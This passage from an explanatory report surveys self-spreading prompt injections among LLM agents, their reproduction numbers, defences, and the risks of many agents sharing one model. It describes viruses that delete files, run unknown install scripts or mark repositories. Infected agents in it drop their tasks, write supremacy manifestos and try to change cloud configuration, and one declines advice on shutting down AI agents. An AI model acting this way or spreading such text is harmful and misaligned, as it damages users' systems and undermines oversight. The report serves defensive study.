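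Infected agents also changed what they worked on. In one whale trial, Haiku agents started writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email access. In one AI supremacy trial, Gemini agents dropped their tasks, wrote manifestos and tried to change a setting on the cloud provider's internal configuration service. Only one trial in 20 went that far; more often, agents discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that hadn't joined.

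Much of the spread came directly from the first agent. When it could reach only one other agent, which had to pass the idea on to the rest, few agents adopted the idea. The results from this setting are therefore better evidence that one persistent agent can persuade others than that an idea can keep spreading from agent to agent.

### A chain of agents that forget their conversations

The second setting tested longer chains. Two agents, each on its own isolated computer, exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. The software then wiped the conversation and left only the files. Any agent infected with the virus next met a new agent, and the process repeated. Each new agent had an empty memory file and an identity file with OpenClaw's default text, which the software loads into the system prompt. Whether an infection grows depends on the share of meetings that produce a new infection and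 the number of agents each infected agent meets.

Some ideologies faded as the messages carrying them continued to spread. A text promoting American dominance turned into a protocol about the agents' dependence on a type of processor and the Linux operating system. An appeal for AI rights became a promise that each agent would treat the next one as real. Agents changed the messages by retelling them in their own words and mixing them with the helpful character described in their default identity files.

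The researchers then evolved new versions in the chain itself. Some kept most of their message over ten hops, for example by including a request that each agent copy the text word for word. No harmful ideology spread among Haiku 4.5 agents in this setting.

### Harmful actions and the identity file

Papadopoulos and colleagues also bred viruses with four practical payloads. These made an agent write an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly mark the files it saved to a code repository, delete files from the user's home directory, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. A fifth payload, meant to steal secrets, failed completely against Haiku but had some success against Gemini.

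The deletion virus described erasing files as tidying up after the previous user of a shared machine. In one experiment, Haiku deleted a folder containing credentials, login keys and a programming project, according to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian trade press report.

The viruses spread much better from the identity file than from other files.

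| Where the infected agent kept the virus | Share of later attempts | Next agent infected | Infected agent failed to pass it on | Next agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by hand | not applicable | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference arose before the virus reached the next agent, because agents that had to open a file to find it often missed or ignored it. When agents did pass the virus on, it took hold in about 71 per cent of cases from the identity file (55 out of 77) and 55 per cent from other files (17 out of 31).

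The agents chose where to store the text, so part of the gap may arise because agents that put the virus in an ordinary file were already less convinced by it. Placing the same text in different files by hand would show how much the choice of file itself matters.

### Which agents were susceptible

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the practical viruses. It deleted the text from its own identity file and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4 had ignored AI supremacy in the coding team but was about as susceptible to the practical viruses as Haiku 4.5, so resistance in one setting does not reliably predict resistance in another.

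The researchers bred these viruses on Haiku, so the results for other models mostly measure how well the viruses transfer. A virus bred on GPT-5.4 might do better against it. Sonnet's result is stronger evidence of resistance, because breeding viruses directly against Sonnet also failed, even with harmless payloads.

An agent's existing instructions also affected how easily it was infected. Agents with an empty identity file were the easiest to infect. A vivid personality gave little protection, and one agent with a pirate persona stayed in character while accepting the installation script and the virus. A queue of coding tasks helped, mainly because infected agents turned to their project files without recruiting anyone. Agents were also more suspicious when their prompt described the conversation as part of an agent network.

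This suspicion may partly explain why the viruses failed on a simulated social network. The researchers found posts that infected the first agent to read them, but that agent's own posts were too vague to infect another. They had some success only after they changed the installation script to overwrite the identity file directly, which meant that conventional malware performed the hardest step. They also searched real posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts but no clear case of sustained spread between agents.

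### Changes over 20 hops

In a separate test, the researchers erased everything except the identity file after each meeting. All four practical viruses survived all 20 hops. The repository and deletion viruses stayed mostly unchanged, because altered copies tended to die out. Copies of the installation virus lost part of their text. The cryptocurrency virus split into two groups, one fairly close to the original and one that had diverged completely.

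Some surviving versions infected more agents than the originals. Successful changes included adding a growing list of the agents that had passed the text on, crediting a named agent, and replacing orders with softer wording. The researchers interpret this as small-scale natural selection. However, they tested each version in 50 meetings, so the results are uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points either way, and small differences between versions could be chance.

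### A shared style

Many of the successful texts sounded alike, whatever they promoted. They read like science fiction, full of resonance, echoes, consciousness, invented protocols and memories that had to survive. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style the "viral persona".

The style may help a virus spread, or it may just be how language models write when asked for a contagious idea. The researchers compared freshly written texts with those that had done well in breeding. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96 per cent of the fresh texts and 99 per cent of the successful ones, while mentions of a coming "convergence" fell from 50 to 14 per cent. Breeding therefore doesn't seem to have created the style. Most of the other models the researchers tried also used these themes, though Llama 3.3 was the main exception.

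The style does seem to help some viruses. Harmful ideologies usually spread less well after a model rewrote them in plain language, though the one promoting American dominance spread better. Rewriting had no consistent effect on the practical viruses. The researchers also shifted the internal activations of two models, Gemma and Qwen, towards the style, and both then contacted other agents more often. But the texts used to identify the style may also have contained stronger appeals to spread, which could explain the increase in contact.

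### A warning that nearly stopped the spread

One extra paragraph in the identity file stopped the practical viruses almost completely. It contained a warning that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and an instruction to refuse any request to both do something and pass it on. In many cases, the warned agent convinced the infected one to clean up its own identity file.

The strongest warning in *AgentWorm*, which prohibited changes to the agent's files, cut the attack's success rate by less than half. The warning discussed here instead describes how the attack works, which may be why it was more effective, but the models and viruses also differed.

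Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to breed viruses that could overcome the warning. They tested more than 150 variants over 15 generations, and none spread beyond one new agent. A few targets carried out the action but refused to pass the virus on.

This is encouraging, but the test used only Haiku 4.5 and only practical payloads. Kimi also tends to include open requests for propagation in the texts it writes, which is exactly what the warning describes. Even without the warning, the same breeding method had failed to produce a deletion virus that could spread among Haiku agents, and the researchers got theirs from Claude Code instead. The failure of further deletion variants is therefore little evidence that the warning works. The researchers also concede that a jailbreak might get an agent to ignore the warning.

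The experiments measured infections, so they also don't show how often a warned agent would refuse legitimate requests. For example, B's job may include passing an instruction from A on to C, or keeping the standing paragraph in the firm's report template.

### A bias carried by numbers

The warning depends on an agent recognising what another agent wants it to spread. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) examined a bias that passes between agents without any message mentioning it. The study relied on the fact that a preference for a particular number can make a language model more likely to name a particular animal. In one model, for example, 613 was linked to lions.

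A related effect occurs in training. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls produced data, such as lists of numbers, that never mentioned owls. A second model trained on the data chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The preference passed only between similar models.

*Thought Virus* requires no training. The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and chose the ten that most increased its preference for each target animal. They then arranged six agents in a chain and instructed the first to love one of these numbers and spread that love. Each agent wrote to the next, and then the researchers asked all six for their favourite animal. They discarded the fewer than 1 per cent of conversations that mentioned the target animal.

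Conversations about random numbers also changed the answers, sometimes drastically, so they are the fairest baseline. In the table, 2 means that agents named the animal twice as often as they did after a conversation about a random number. The figures are averages over the ten chosen numbers.

| Animal | First agent | Third agent | Sixth agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
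| Lion | 20.2 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Panda | 6.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The bias weakened quickly but did not disappear. At the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for three of the ten animals, and the largest increase over random numbers was about seven times. Weckbecker and colleagues also report an increase of up to 437 times at that distance, but this compares the best number with agents that had no conversation.

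The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that made the model more accurate on a quiz about common misconceptions with numbers that made it less accurate. The average gap was 1.0 percentage point at the first agent and 0.4 at the third, where it amounted to about three of the 684 questions. The conversation itself lowered accuracy more, since even with the "truthful" numbers every agent scored at least four points below its normal 78.7 per cent. The preprint's subtitle uses the phrase "viral misalignment", but the version of *Thought Virus* listed by the machine-learning conference ICML uses the more modest "spreading subliminal biases".

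The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* considers ordinary mind viruses easy to mitigate at present but expects this subliminal kind to be much harder to filter or monitor. That seems right for the hidden association, because "613" has no visible connection to lions. In this experiment, though, the agents openly discussed their love of a number, which would look strange in a conversation about a market report. A less conspicuous carrier would be more worrying, but the experiment didn't test one. The association is also specific to a model, so the number may not have it for an agent built on a different model.

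### Whether agents really adopt anything

Papadopoulos and colleagues write that agents "adopt" ideas and persuade others, and some of their evidence supports taking these words fairly literally. The whale agents developed the idea beyond what they had heard. When the researchers asked one infected agent for advice on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents, it declined, citing a covenant in its files about the worth of such minds. The researchers hadn't mentioned the covenant in their question. Reasons also seem to matter, since Haiku spread the deletion virus once Claude Code had found an innocent explanation for the deletion.

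A more sceptical reading is that the agents were playing a role. In the chain, the system prompt instructs each agent to embody the persona in its identity file, so an agent that copies a creed into that file and then acts on it is following instructions. Many of the most durable viruses relied on exact copying, which an agent can do without believing the text. Some agents also kept spreading a text after its original ideology had largely disappeared, which would be odd if belief in that ideology were driving the spread.

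Comparing viruses that give reasons with otherwise identical ones that only give orders would help test whether agents are actually convinced. Removing the science-fiction style comes close to this, but the plain versions still contained arguments. Deleting the text and checking whether the goal remains would be too strict a test. The goal would disappear because the infection changes no weights, but an agent would also forget its user's goals if somebody deleted them from its context and files.

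"Persuasion" therefore seems a fair word for the messages, because the reasons in them can affect whether an agent complies. The evidence for "adoption" is weaker. Text in a file can steer an agent's later behaviour, sometimes well beyond the original request, but this does not show that the agent holds a belief as a person would.

### Whether developers should test which ideas spread

Agents increasingly read text written by other agents, so a false or harmful idea that language models readily accept could circulate widely before a person noticed. Testing a model only in conversation with a user would miss this. Before release, developers could instead put agents in realistic teams, have one agent introduce an idea and record which others adopt it. Harmless ideas are worth testing too, because nobody had asked the whale agents to build their new project. Papadopoulos and colleagues call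 for larger and longer experiments, and for research into whether models get better at persuading each other as they become more capable.

One reply is that attackers usually have easier options, so the effort might be better spent elsewhere. In a shared workspace, an attacker who controls one agent can already reach the machine, and on a social network, posting spam is simpler. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept this for current systems, but they expect mind viruses to become more useful to attackers when companies run many specialised agents and outsiders can reach the one with valuable permissions only through several others.

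The tests could also give false reassurance. GPT-5.4 would have passed a test of AI supremacy in the coding team but failed one with practical viruses in the chain. This is a good reason to test several settings and to treat a pass as evidence about those settings only. Searching for contagious ideas also produces contagious texts, and Papadopoulos and colleagues have published theirs. The risk seems acceptable while a short warning stops most of them, but it would grow if someone found a way around the warning.

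## When an infection grows and when it dies out

A prompt virus that works in a laboratory may still disappear quickly among real agents. Whether it grows depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects. R is the product of three quantities:

*R* = *k* × *s* × *u*

Here *k* is the number of agents that an infected agent contacts before somebody cleans it up, *s* is the chance that it sends the text to a given contact, and *u* is the chance that the recipient takes it up. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that *s* was about 77 per cent and *u* about 71 per cent when agents kept a mind virus in their identity file, so slightly more than half of contacts produced a new infection.

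Suppose each contact has a 0.5 chance of passing on the infection. If each infected agent contacts only one other, it infects 0.5 agents on average, so R is 0.5. A hundred infected agents then infect 50, which infect 25, and the infection dies out after reaching about 200 agents in all. With six contacts each, R is 3, and a hundred infected agents infect 300, which infect 900.

A virus with an R below 1 can still do harm. Each agent that the attacker directly infects leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infections, including its own, so at an R of 0.9, 100 direct infections lead to about 1,000 in total.

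If a share *v* of all agents is immune and ignores the text, R falls to R × (1 − *v*). The infection shrinks once *v* exceeds 1 − 1/R.

| Contacts before clean-up | R at 0.5 per contact | Share of agents that must be immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | none |
| 4 | 2 | more than 50% |
| 6 | 3 | more than 67% |
| 20 | 10 | more than 90% |

A defence that works only some of the time gives partial immunity. If a warning in every agent's instructions cut the chance of uptake by 40 per cent, an R of 3 would fall to 1.8, and the infection would still grow.

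### Chains, hubs and shared files

If every agent hands its work to just one other, as in a simple delegation chain, R can't exceed 1. A virus with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each hand-over has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

Hubs have the opposite effect. Suppose that 90 agents each send and receive one message a week, and ten coordinators each send and receive 21. Owners clean up infected agents after a week, and each message from an infected agent has a 30 per cent chance of infecting its recipient. Coordinators receive 210 of the 300 weekly messages, so a newly infected agent is a coordinator 70 per cent of the time. The average infected agent therefore sends 15 messages (0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 1), and R is 4.5. Using the average for all agents, which is three messages, would give an R of only 0.9.

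Defenders can also stop an infection more efficiently by protecting the hubs. Making the ten coordinators immune would reduce R to 0.09, whereas a defender who chose agents at random would have to protect about 78 of the 100 to bring R below 1.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found a similar concentration in simulated offices and households. Each person had a private assistant running on OpenClaw, and the assistants never communicated directly. An assistant read a poisoned file, stored its instructions in memory and later put them into a new file, which another person's assistant read. In the main version, the assistant also sent each new file to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the malicious text.

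In the largest simulations, with 30 assistants each, those infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. R then fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Over the whole run, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files had the most readers in that run.

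Shared files make *k* harder to count, because a file can go on infecting readers after its author is clean. Suppose agent B writes an infected summary on Monday, and B's owner cleans B on Tuesday but leaves the summary in place. If three agents a week open the summary for ten weeks, and each reading has a 0.5 chance of infecting the reader, B's one day of infection leads to an average of 15 more infections. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a run in which a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. Wiping an assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak if the assistant can open the file again.

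The infection still grew slowly, by about one assistant every two time steps. Assistants that read an infected file usually adopted the malicious goal (69 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model), but only 18 to 55 per cent of the files that clean assistants read were infected. The researchers invented the office schedule that determined which files each assistant read, so the measured R depends partly on their choices.

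### Why a long chain doesn't prove that R is above 1

An experiment can keep a virus spreading by supplying new agents to infect. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided those meetings among the agents infected at the previous hop. Suppose there are 50 meetings per hop and each has a one in ten chance of passing on the virus. About five agents become infected, and each then meets ten new agents. The chain has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving ten hops. If real agents met only two others before clean-up, R would be 0.2 and the same virus would die out almost immediately.

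Papadopoulos and colleagues sensibly use this method to measure the chance of infection per meeting, *p*, and how it changes from hop to hop. They note that exponential growth would also require each agent to meet more than 1/*p* others.

Experiments can also understate how long chains would grow. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 65 of the 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended while the infection might still have been spreading, or after it had reached every assistant. The researchers corrected for this with a method from medical statistics for patients who are still alive when a study ends, and estimated that 85 per cent of the DeepSeek chains would have reached a seventh hop. With GPT-5.6 Luna, about half of the surviving chains died out every two hops. Luna's infections still reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants in the larger simulations, which had more assistants to infect and started each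 run with three infected files instead of one.

Researchers need a contact rate to calculate R from a success rate, and they often have to assume one. *AgentWorm* assumes five contacts per interaction cycle, which gives 4.2 new infections per cycle for the most compliant model, MiniMax-M2.5, and 2.0 for the most resistant, Kimi-K2.5. If owners clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, the projected infection for Kimi levels off at about 95 per cent of agents. By the same formulas, about 37 per cent would stay infected even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, and the infection would die out only if they cleaned more than two thirds.

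With one contact per cycle instead of five, cleaning 29 per cent would be enough. The projection therefore depends heavily on the contact rate, which nobody has measured in real use. *AgentWorm* also goes too far in claiming that any R above 1 guarantees an outbreak. An infection that starts with one agent can die out by chance, especially when most infected agents infect nobody.

### A million agents and one image

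The best-known early simulation of exponential spread, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024), used an image instead of text. It simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that accepts pictures. In each round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the picture in its own album. The researchers had adjusted the pixels of one picture so that agents would select it and produce a specific harmful sentence.

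Let β be the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, which happened when newer pictures pushed the malicious one out of its album. With *c* as the share of agents that carry the picture, the simulation approximately follows this equation:

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

Only half the agents ask questions in any round, so an infected agent infects up to β/2 others per round. It stays infected for an average of 1/γ rounds, so it infects up to R = β/(2γ) others in total. If β is no more than 2γ, R is at most 1 and the infection dies out. Otherwise the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.15, for example, R is 3 and the share of agents carrying the picture settles at two thirds.

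In the million-agent run, almost every agent had produced the harmful sentence within 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues present this as the result of infecting a single agent, but they also report starting with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing time. Their formula suggests that starting with one album would have added about 14 rounds. This doesn't change the main conclusion, because exponential growth quickly makes up a thousandfold difference.

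The experiment assumed that every agent talked to a random partner in every round, which is close to ideal for a virus. The software also copied the picture exactly, whereas an agent that passes on text may summarise or reword it. Smaller albums slowed the spread. When albums could hold only two pictures, 44 to 56 per cent of agents produced the harmful sentence in the sixteenth round, compared with 78 to 90 per cent when albums could hold ten.

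When half the agents ran on a different model, InstructBLIP, the picture still infected almost all of the agents, but the researchers had designed it to work on both models. For comparison, they also tried malicious instructions in ordinary text, which infected no agents.

Text prompts have spread much better in later experiments with more capable models and real agent software, though these experiments used dozens of agents at most. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that keeps β below 2γ. The short warning used against the practical mind viruses would meet that condition in the experiment that tested it, because it reduced uptake almost to zero.

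### Contagion that comes from the measurement

The number of infected agents doesn't show how many times the infection passed from one agent to another. If A, B and C are all infected by reading the same malicious web page, R is zero because none of them infected another agent. To distinguish this from a chain of transmission, researchers have to trace which agent infected which, or repeat the experiment with communication between agents switched off.

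*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) shows how misleading results can be without such checks. The paper is about whether agents influence one another's answers, not about prompt viruses, but the same problem arises. It measures how unevenly agents' answers fall into a set of categories, then divides that by the unevenness in a reference group whose agents don't communicate. A ratio above 1 seems to show that contact between agents amplifies a bias.

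In a simulation, the ratio averaged 1.40 when agents worked with images and 0.84 with text. But one module of the simulator added noise and a shift to the answers whenever the input was an image, and without it the image ratio fell to 0.87. With the module on, the ratio was about 1.5 even for agents that couldn't communicate, so contagion can't have caused the high ratio.

Small samples caused another false alarm. Five repetitions of one test on a real model gave a ratio of 3.3, but later tests with at least 15 repetitions and tighter controls gave about 1. Liu also reports that different versions of an earlier experiment on memory produced values of 0, 8.17 and 11.45 because the baseline kept changing.

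Amplification did appear in one real model, GPT-4o-mini, which had a ratio of 1.72 with images and 1.02 with text. Liu takes this as support for the simulation's original prediction, but the tests on real models didn't include agents that saw images without communicating, the comparison that exposed the error in the simulation. The images alone may therefore explain the 1.72.

### What has happened on Moltbook

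The best place to look for a real outbreak has been Moltbook, a social network where tens of thousands of AI agents interacted at its peak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites Riegler and Gautam, who counted 506 posts within 72 hours that contained prompt injections aimed at AI readers. Attempts were therefore common, but Papadopoulos and colleagues searched the site and found no evidence that any mind virus had spread very successfully.

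This suggests that R was below 1 for the texts people tried under that site's conditions. It also fits the failure of mind viruses on the researchers' simulated social network. But a search of public activity could miss an infection that spread through private messages or stayed in agents' files, and it gives little information about what a well-funded attacker could do.

Many small infections could also have occurred with R below 1. If each of the 506 posts had infected one agent and R had been 0.5, about 1,000 agents would have become infected without anything that looked like an outbreak.

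### The argument for a large outbreak

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler describes an attacker who spends months collecting email addresses and other ways to reach people's agents. Once enough people let AI read their messages, which Miessler expects in late 2026 or early 2027, the attacker releases prompts that steal data and send themselves to each victim's contacts. Miessler also expects open models to match GPT-6 or Fable 5 around then, which would give attackers a powerful tool without built-in restrictions.

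The argument needs four premises:

1. Many agents read incoming messages.
2. Those agents can send messages without effective checks.
3. One text, or a small set of texts, works on many of them.
4. Owners and developers are slow to remove it.

If all four hold, R could easily exceed 1, because email allows so many contacts. Suppose an infected agent would write to 200 people, and a fifth of them, or 40, have an agent that reads their mail. If the infected agent sends the text half the time and each receiving agent has a 10 per cent chance of taking it up, R is 2. The table shows how some of the main objections would change this invented example.

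| Change | Agents within reach | Chance of sending | Chance of uptake | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50% | 10% | 2 |
| Users must approve messages and approve one in 20 | 40 | 2.5% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Users approve half of them out of habit | 40 | 25% | 10% | 1 |
| The text fails on three quarters of set-ups | 40 | 50% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| The mail service blocks the agent after 20 messages | 4 | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |

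The easiest premise to accept is that people increasingly use agents that read messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites two new consumer products, Grok Bot and Meta's Muse, as always-on agents that read and write files for their users. But an assistant that summarises mail only when asked makes fewer contacts than one that checks the inbox every few minutes, and one without permission to send messages can't pass anything on.

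Open routes for sending have existed, such as the flaw in ChatGPT's email access that TechRadar described. OpenAI could fix it centrally, but agents that people run themselves depend on their owners' settings. OpenClaw, for instance, lets agents contact any public website by default. *Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends asking the user before an agent uploads anything to a new destination. Asking would stop the main version of the paper's attack if users refused rather than approved out of habit.

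It is much less certain that one text would work on many agents. Shared models make this more likely, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* had to develop a separate text for each of its four models. GPT-5.6 Luna required 4,002 development runs. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when the infection was reaching a second hop only about 20 per cent of the time. Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage, so more runs might have produced a working text. Each finished text worked in offices and households it had not been tuned on, and with new malicious goals. Miessler's forecast therefore depends largely on whether better open models reduce the cost of this search faster than developers can make their agents more resistant.

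Slow clean-up is plausible for some flaws. Joos reported one in Copilot for Word that went unfixed for a long time. But slow clean-up is less likely in a large outbreak, because people would notice it sooner. Miessler expects victims to notice a mass release of stolen data within hours and change their passwords. He expects a smaller, more targeted attack to go unnoticed for months. Still, a fast virus might spread widely in less than a day. If R is 2 and each generation takes an hour, one infection leads to more than a million new ones in the 20th generation, 20 hours later, as long as enough uninfected agents remain.

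An attacker may also not need a virus. In Miessler's scenario, the attacker already has a long list of addresses and could send an ordinary prompt injection to all of them. This is simpler because the prompt only has to hijack each agent once and doesn't have to survive copying. Self-copying helps most when it reaches agents that outsiders can't contact, or when a message from a colleague gets past a filter that would block a stranger's. It can also help an infection return. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that owners may have to reset most infected agents at once to prevent the virus from spreading back.

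The size of this advantage depends on R. When R is 0.1, copying adds only about 11 per cent to the number of victims the attacker reaches directly, which would hardly justify thousands of development runs. When R is 0.5, copying doubles that number, so the attacker could benefit from it well before a self-sustaining outbreak is possible.

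## What happens when many agents share one model

A model monoculture is an ecosystem in which many agents depend on one model, or on a few models trained alike. An attacker may need only one text to fool them all. Even without an attacker, a second opinion adds little if it comes from an agent that misses the same things.

### What agents can have in common

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the program that runs the agent's loop, and the scaffold is additional software that provides tools and memory. Agents can share any of these parts, or a system prompt, and differ in the rest.

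| What the agents share | What can go wrong in all of them | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A, B and C overlook the same false figure | Retraining the model, or replacing it in some agents |
| The training recipe | Models from different companies choose the same wrong answer | A model trained in another way, if one exists |
| The agent software | A virus gets into a file that every copy of the program loads | An update to the program |
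| The system prompt | Every agent obeys any message signed "coordinator", because the prompt tells it to | A new prompt |

Changing the model doesn't help much if the weakness is in the software. The infection in *AgentWorm* worked on all five models, for example, because it exploited the way OpenClaw loads its files.

Agents can also look more diverse than they are. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each use a different method to build a portfolio, and another agent acts as chief investment officer. According to the paper, if they all run on one model, their shared errors could turn 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". The risk arises mainly where the agents judge one another's proposals. The calculations are fairly safe because conventional programs do them.

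Concern about widespread reliance on one system predates language models. In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security experts argued in a report called *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance allowed a single flaw to affect most of the world's computers. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan extended the idea to decisions, showing that firms can make worse hires overall when they all use one ranking algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues examined the effect on the people being judged, such as applicants who may be rejected everywhere because employers share an algorithm.

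### The same average with a different spread

Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working on any given agent, and a company runs 1,000 agents. The company loses an average of 10 agents per attack, whichever models they run on. If the agents fail independently, it loses between 3 and 18 of them in about 99 per cent of attacks. If they always fail together, it loses none in 99 attacks out of 100 and all 1,000 in the remaining one.

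| Number of models | Agents on each | Average loss | Chance of losing any agents | Chance of losing at least half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 4.9% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 9.6% | about 1 in 40 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | almost 100% | practically zero |

The table assumes that the models fail independently and that an attack that works on one agent works on every agent using the same model. The second assumption is too strict. Language models generate text partly at random, and each agent has different text in its context, so agents that share a model don't all respond the same way. In *AgentWorm*, attacks on each model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

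A "1 per cent chance" can therefore mean two things. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the text works on the model at all, a company with 1,000 identical agents loses either all of them or none. If the text works on that model in 1 per cent of attempts, the company loses about 10. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes. For example, one text in ten might work on a model, and then only in a tenth of attempts. The average loss is still 10 agents, but nine attacks out of ten do nothing and the tenth compromises about 100.

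The average itself changes when agents affect one another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies agents in financial markets, where some agents' actions change the conditions all of them respond to, so shared errors can build up over time instead of averaging out. Similarly, a prompt virus's reproduction number rises when its text works on more of an infected agent's contacts.

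### A checker that misses the same flaws

Suppose C misses 10 per cent of the flaws in the tables, and so does the model B uses to check them. If their errors are independent, both miss a given flaw 1 per cent of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss it 10 per cent of the time, and the checker is useless. For cases in between, let *p* be the chance that each misses a flaw and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones:

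*P*(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, this gives 0.01 + 0.054, or 6.4 per cent. Of 1,000 flaws, C overlooks 100. An independent checker would leave 10 of those in the tables, but this one leaves 64.

Agents that share a model can also fail to refuse the same harmful orders. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a harmful order can pass from agent A to B to C as long as it triggers none of their safety filters. If each agent independently lets through 10 per cent of such orders, one in 1,000 gets past all three. If they share a model and always fail on the same orders, the rate rises to one in ten.

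With more than two checkers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate how often all of them are wrong at once, according to a proof reported in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of flaws and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, the chance that all three miss the same flaw can be anywhere from 2.8 to 6.4 per cent.

A shared model also lets a hostile C test altered tables on its own copy of the checker until a version passes, then send B that version. The 10 per cent miss rate describes ordinary flaws, so it doesn't apply to tables selected this way. B can make the attack harder by checking with a different public model, since C then has to guess which one B uses, but C can get access to that model too.

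### How alike different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

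Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Shared errors have the same practical effect whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

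Models sold under different brand names may not be independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. Anthropic has also alleged that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, in which case a firm paying for both companies' models could unknowingly get answers only from Claude.

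Two other studies from 2026 used models as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with a trusted label. The last column of the table applies the checker formula to their correlations, again assuming that each model misses 10 per cent of flaws.

| Pair of models | Correlation of errors | Chance that both miss a flaw |
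|---|---|---|
| Independent models, for comparison | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading commercial model and a small open one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Any two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on average | 0.56 | 6.0% |

Using a model from a second company gave no more independence than using a second Gemini model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

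Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the test. When a label is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Suppose three models each appear to be wrong on 8 per cent of questions, but 3 per cent of the labels are wrong and the remaining errors are independent. The measured correlation would be about 0.36 even with no shared blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation among their small open models, but those models make many more mistakes of their own, so the result is less reassuring for the leading models.

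Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, most of them older than those in the table. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would predict fewer than one. A standard formula converts *k* correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

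*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges, *n*, is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise *n* above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

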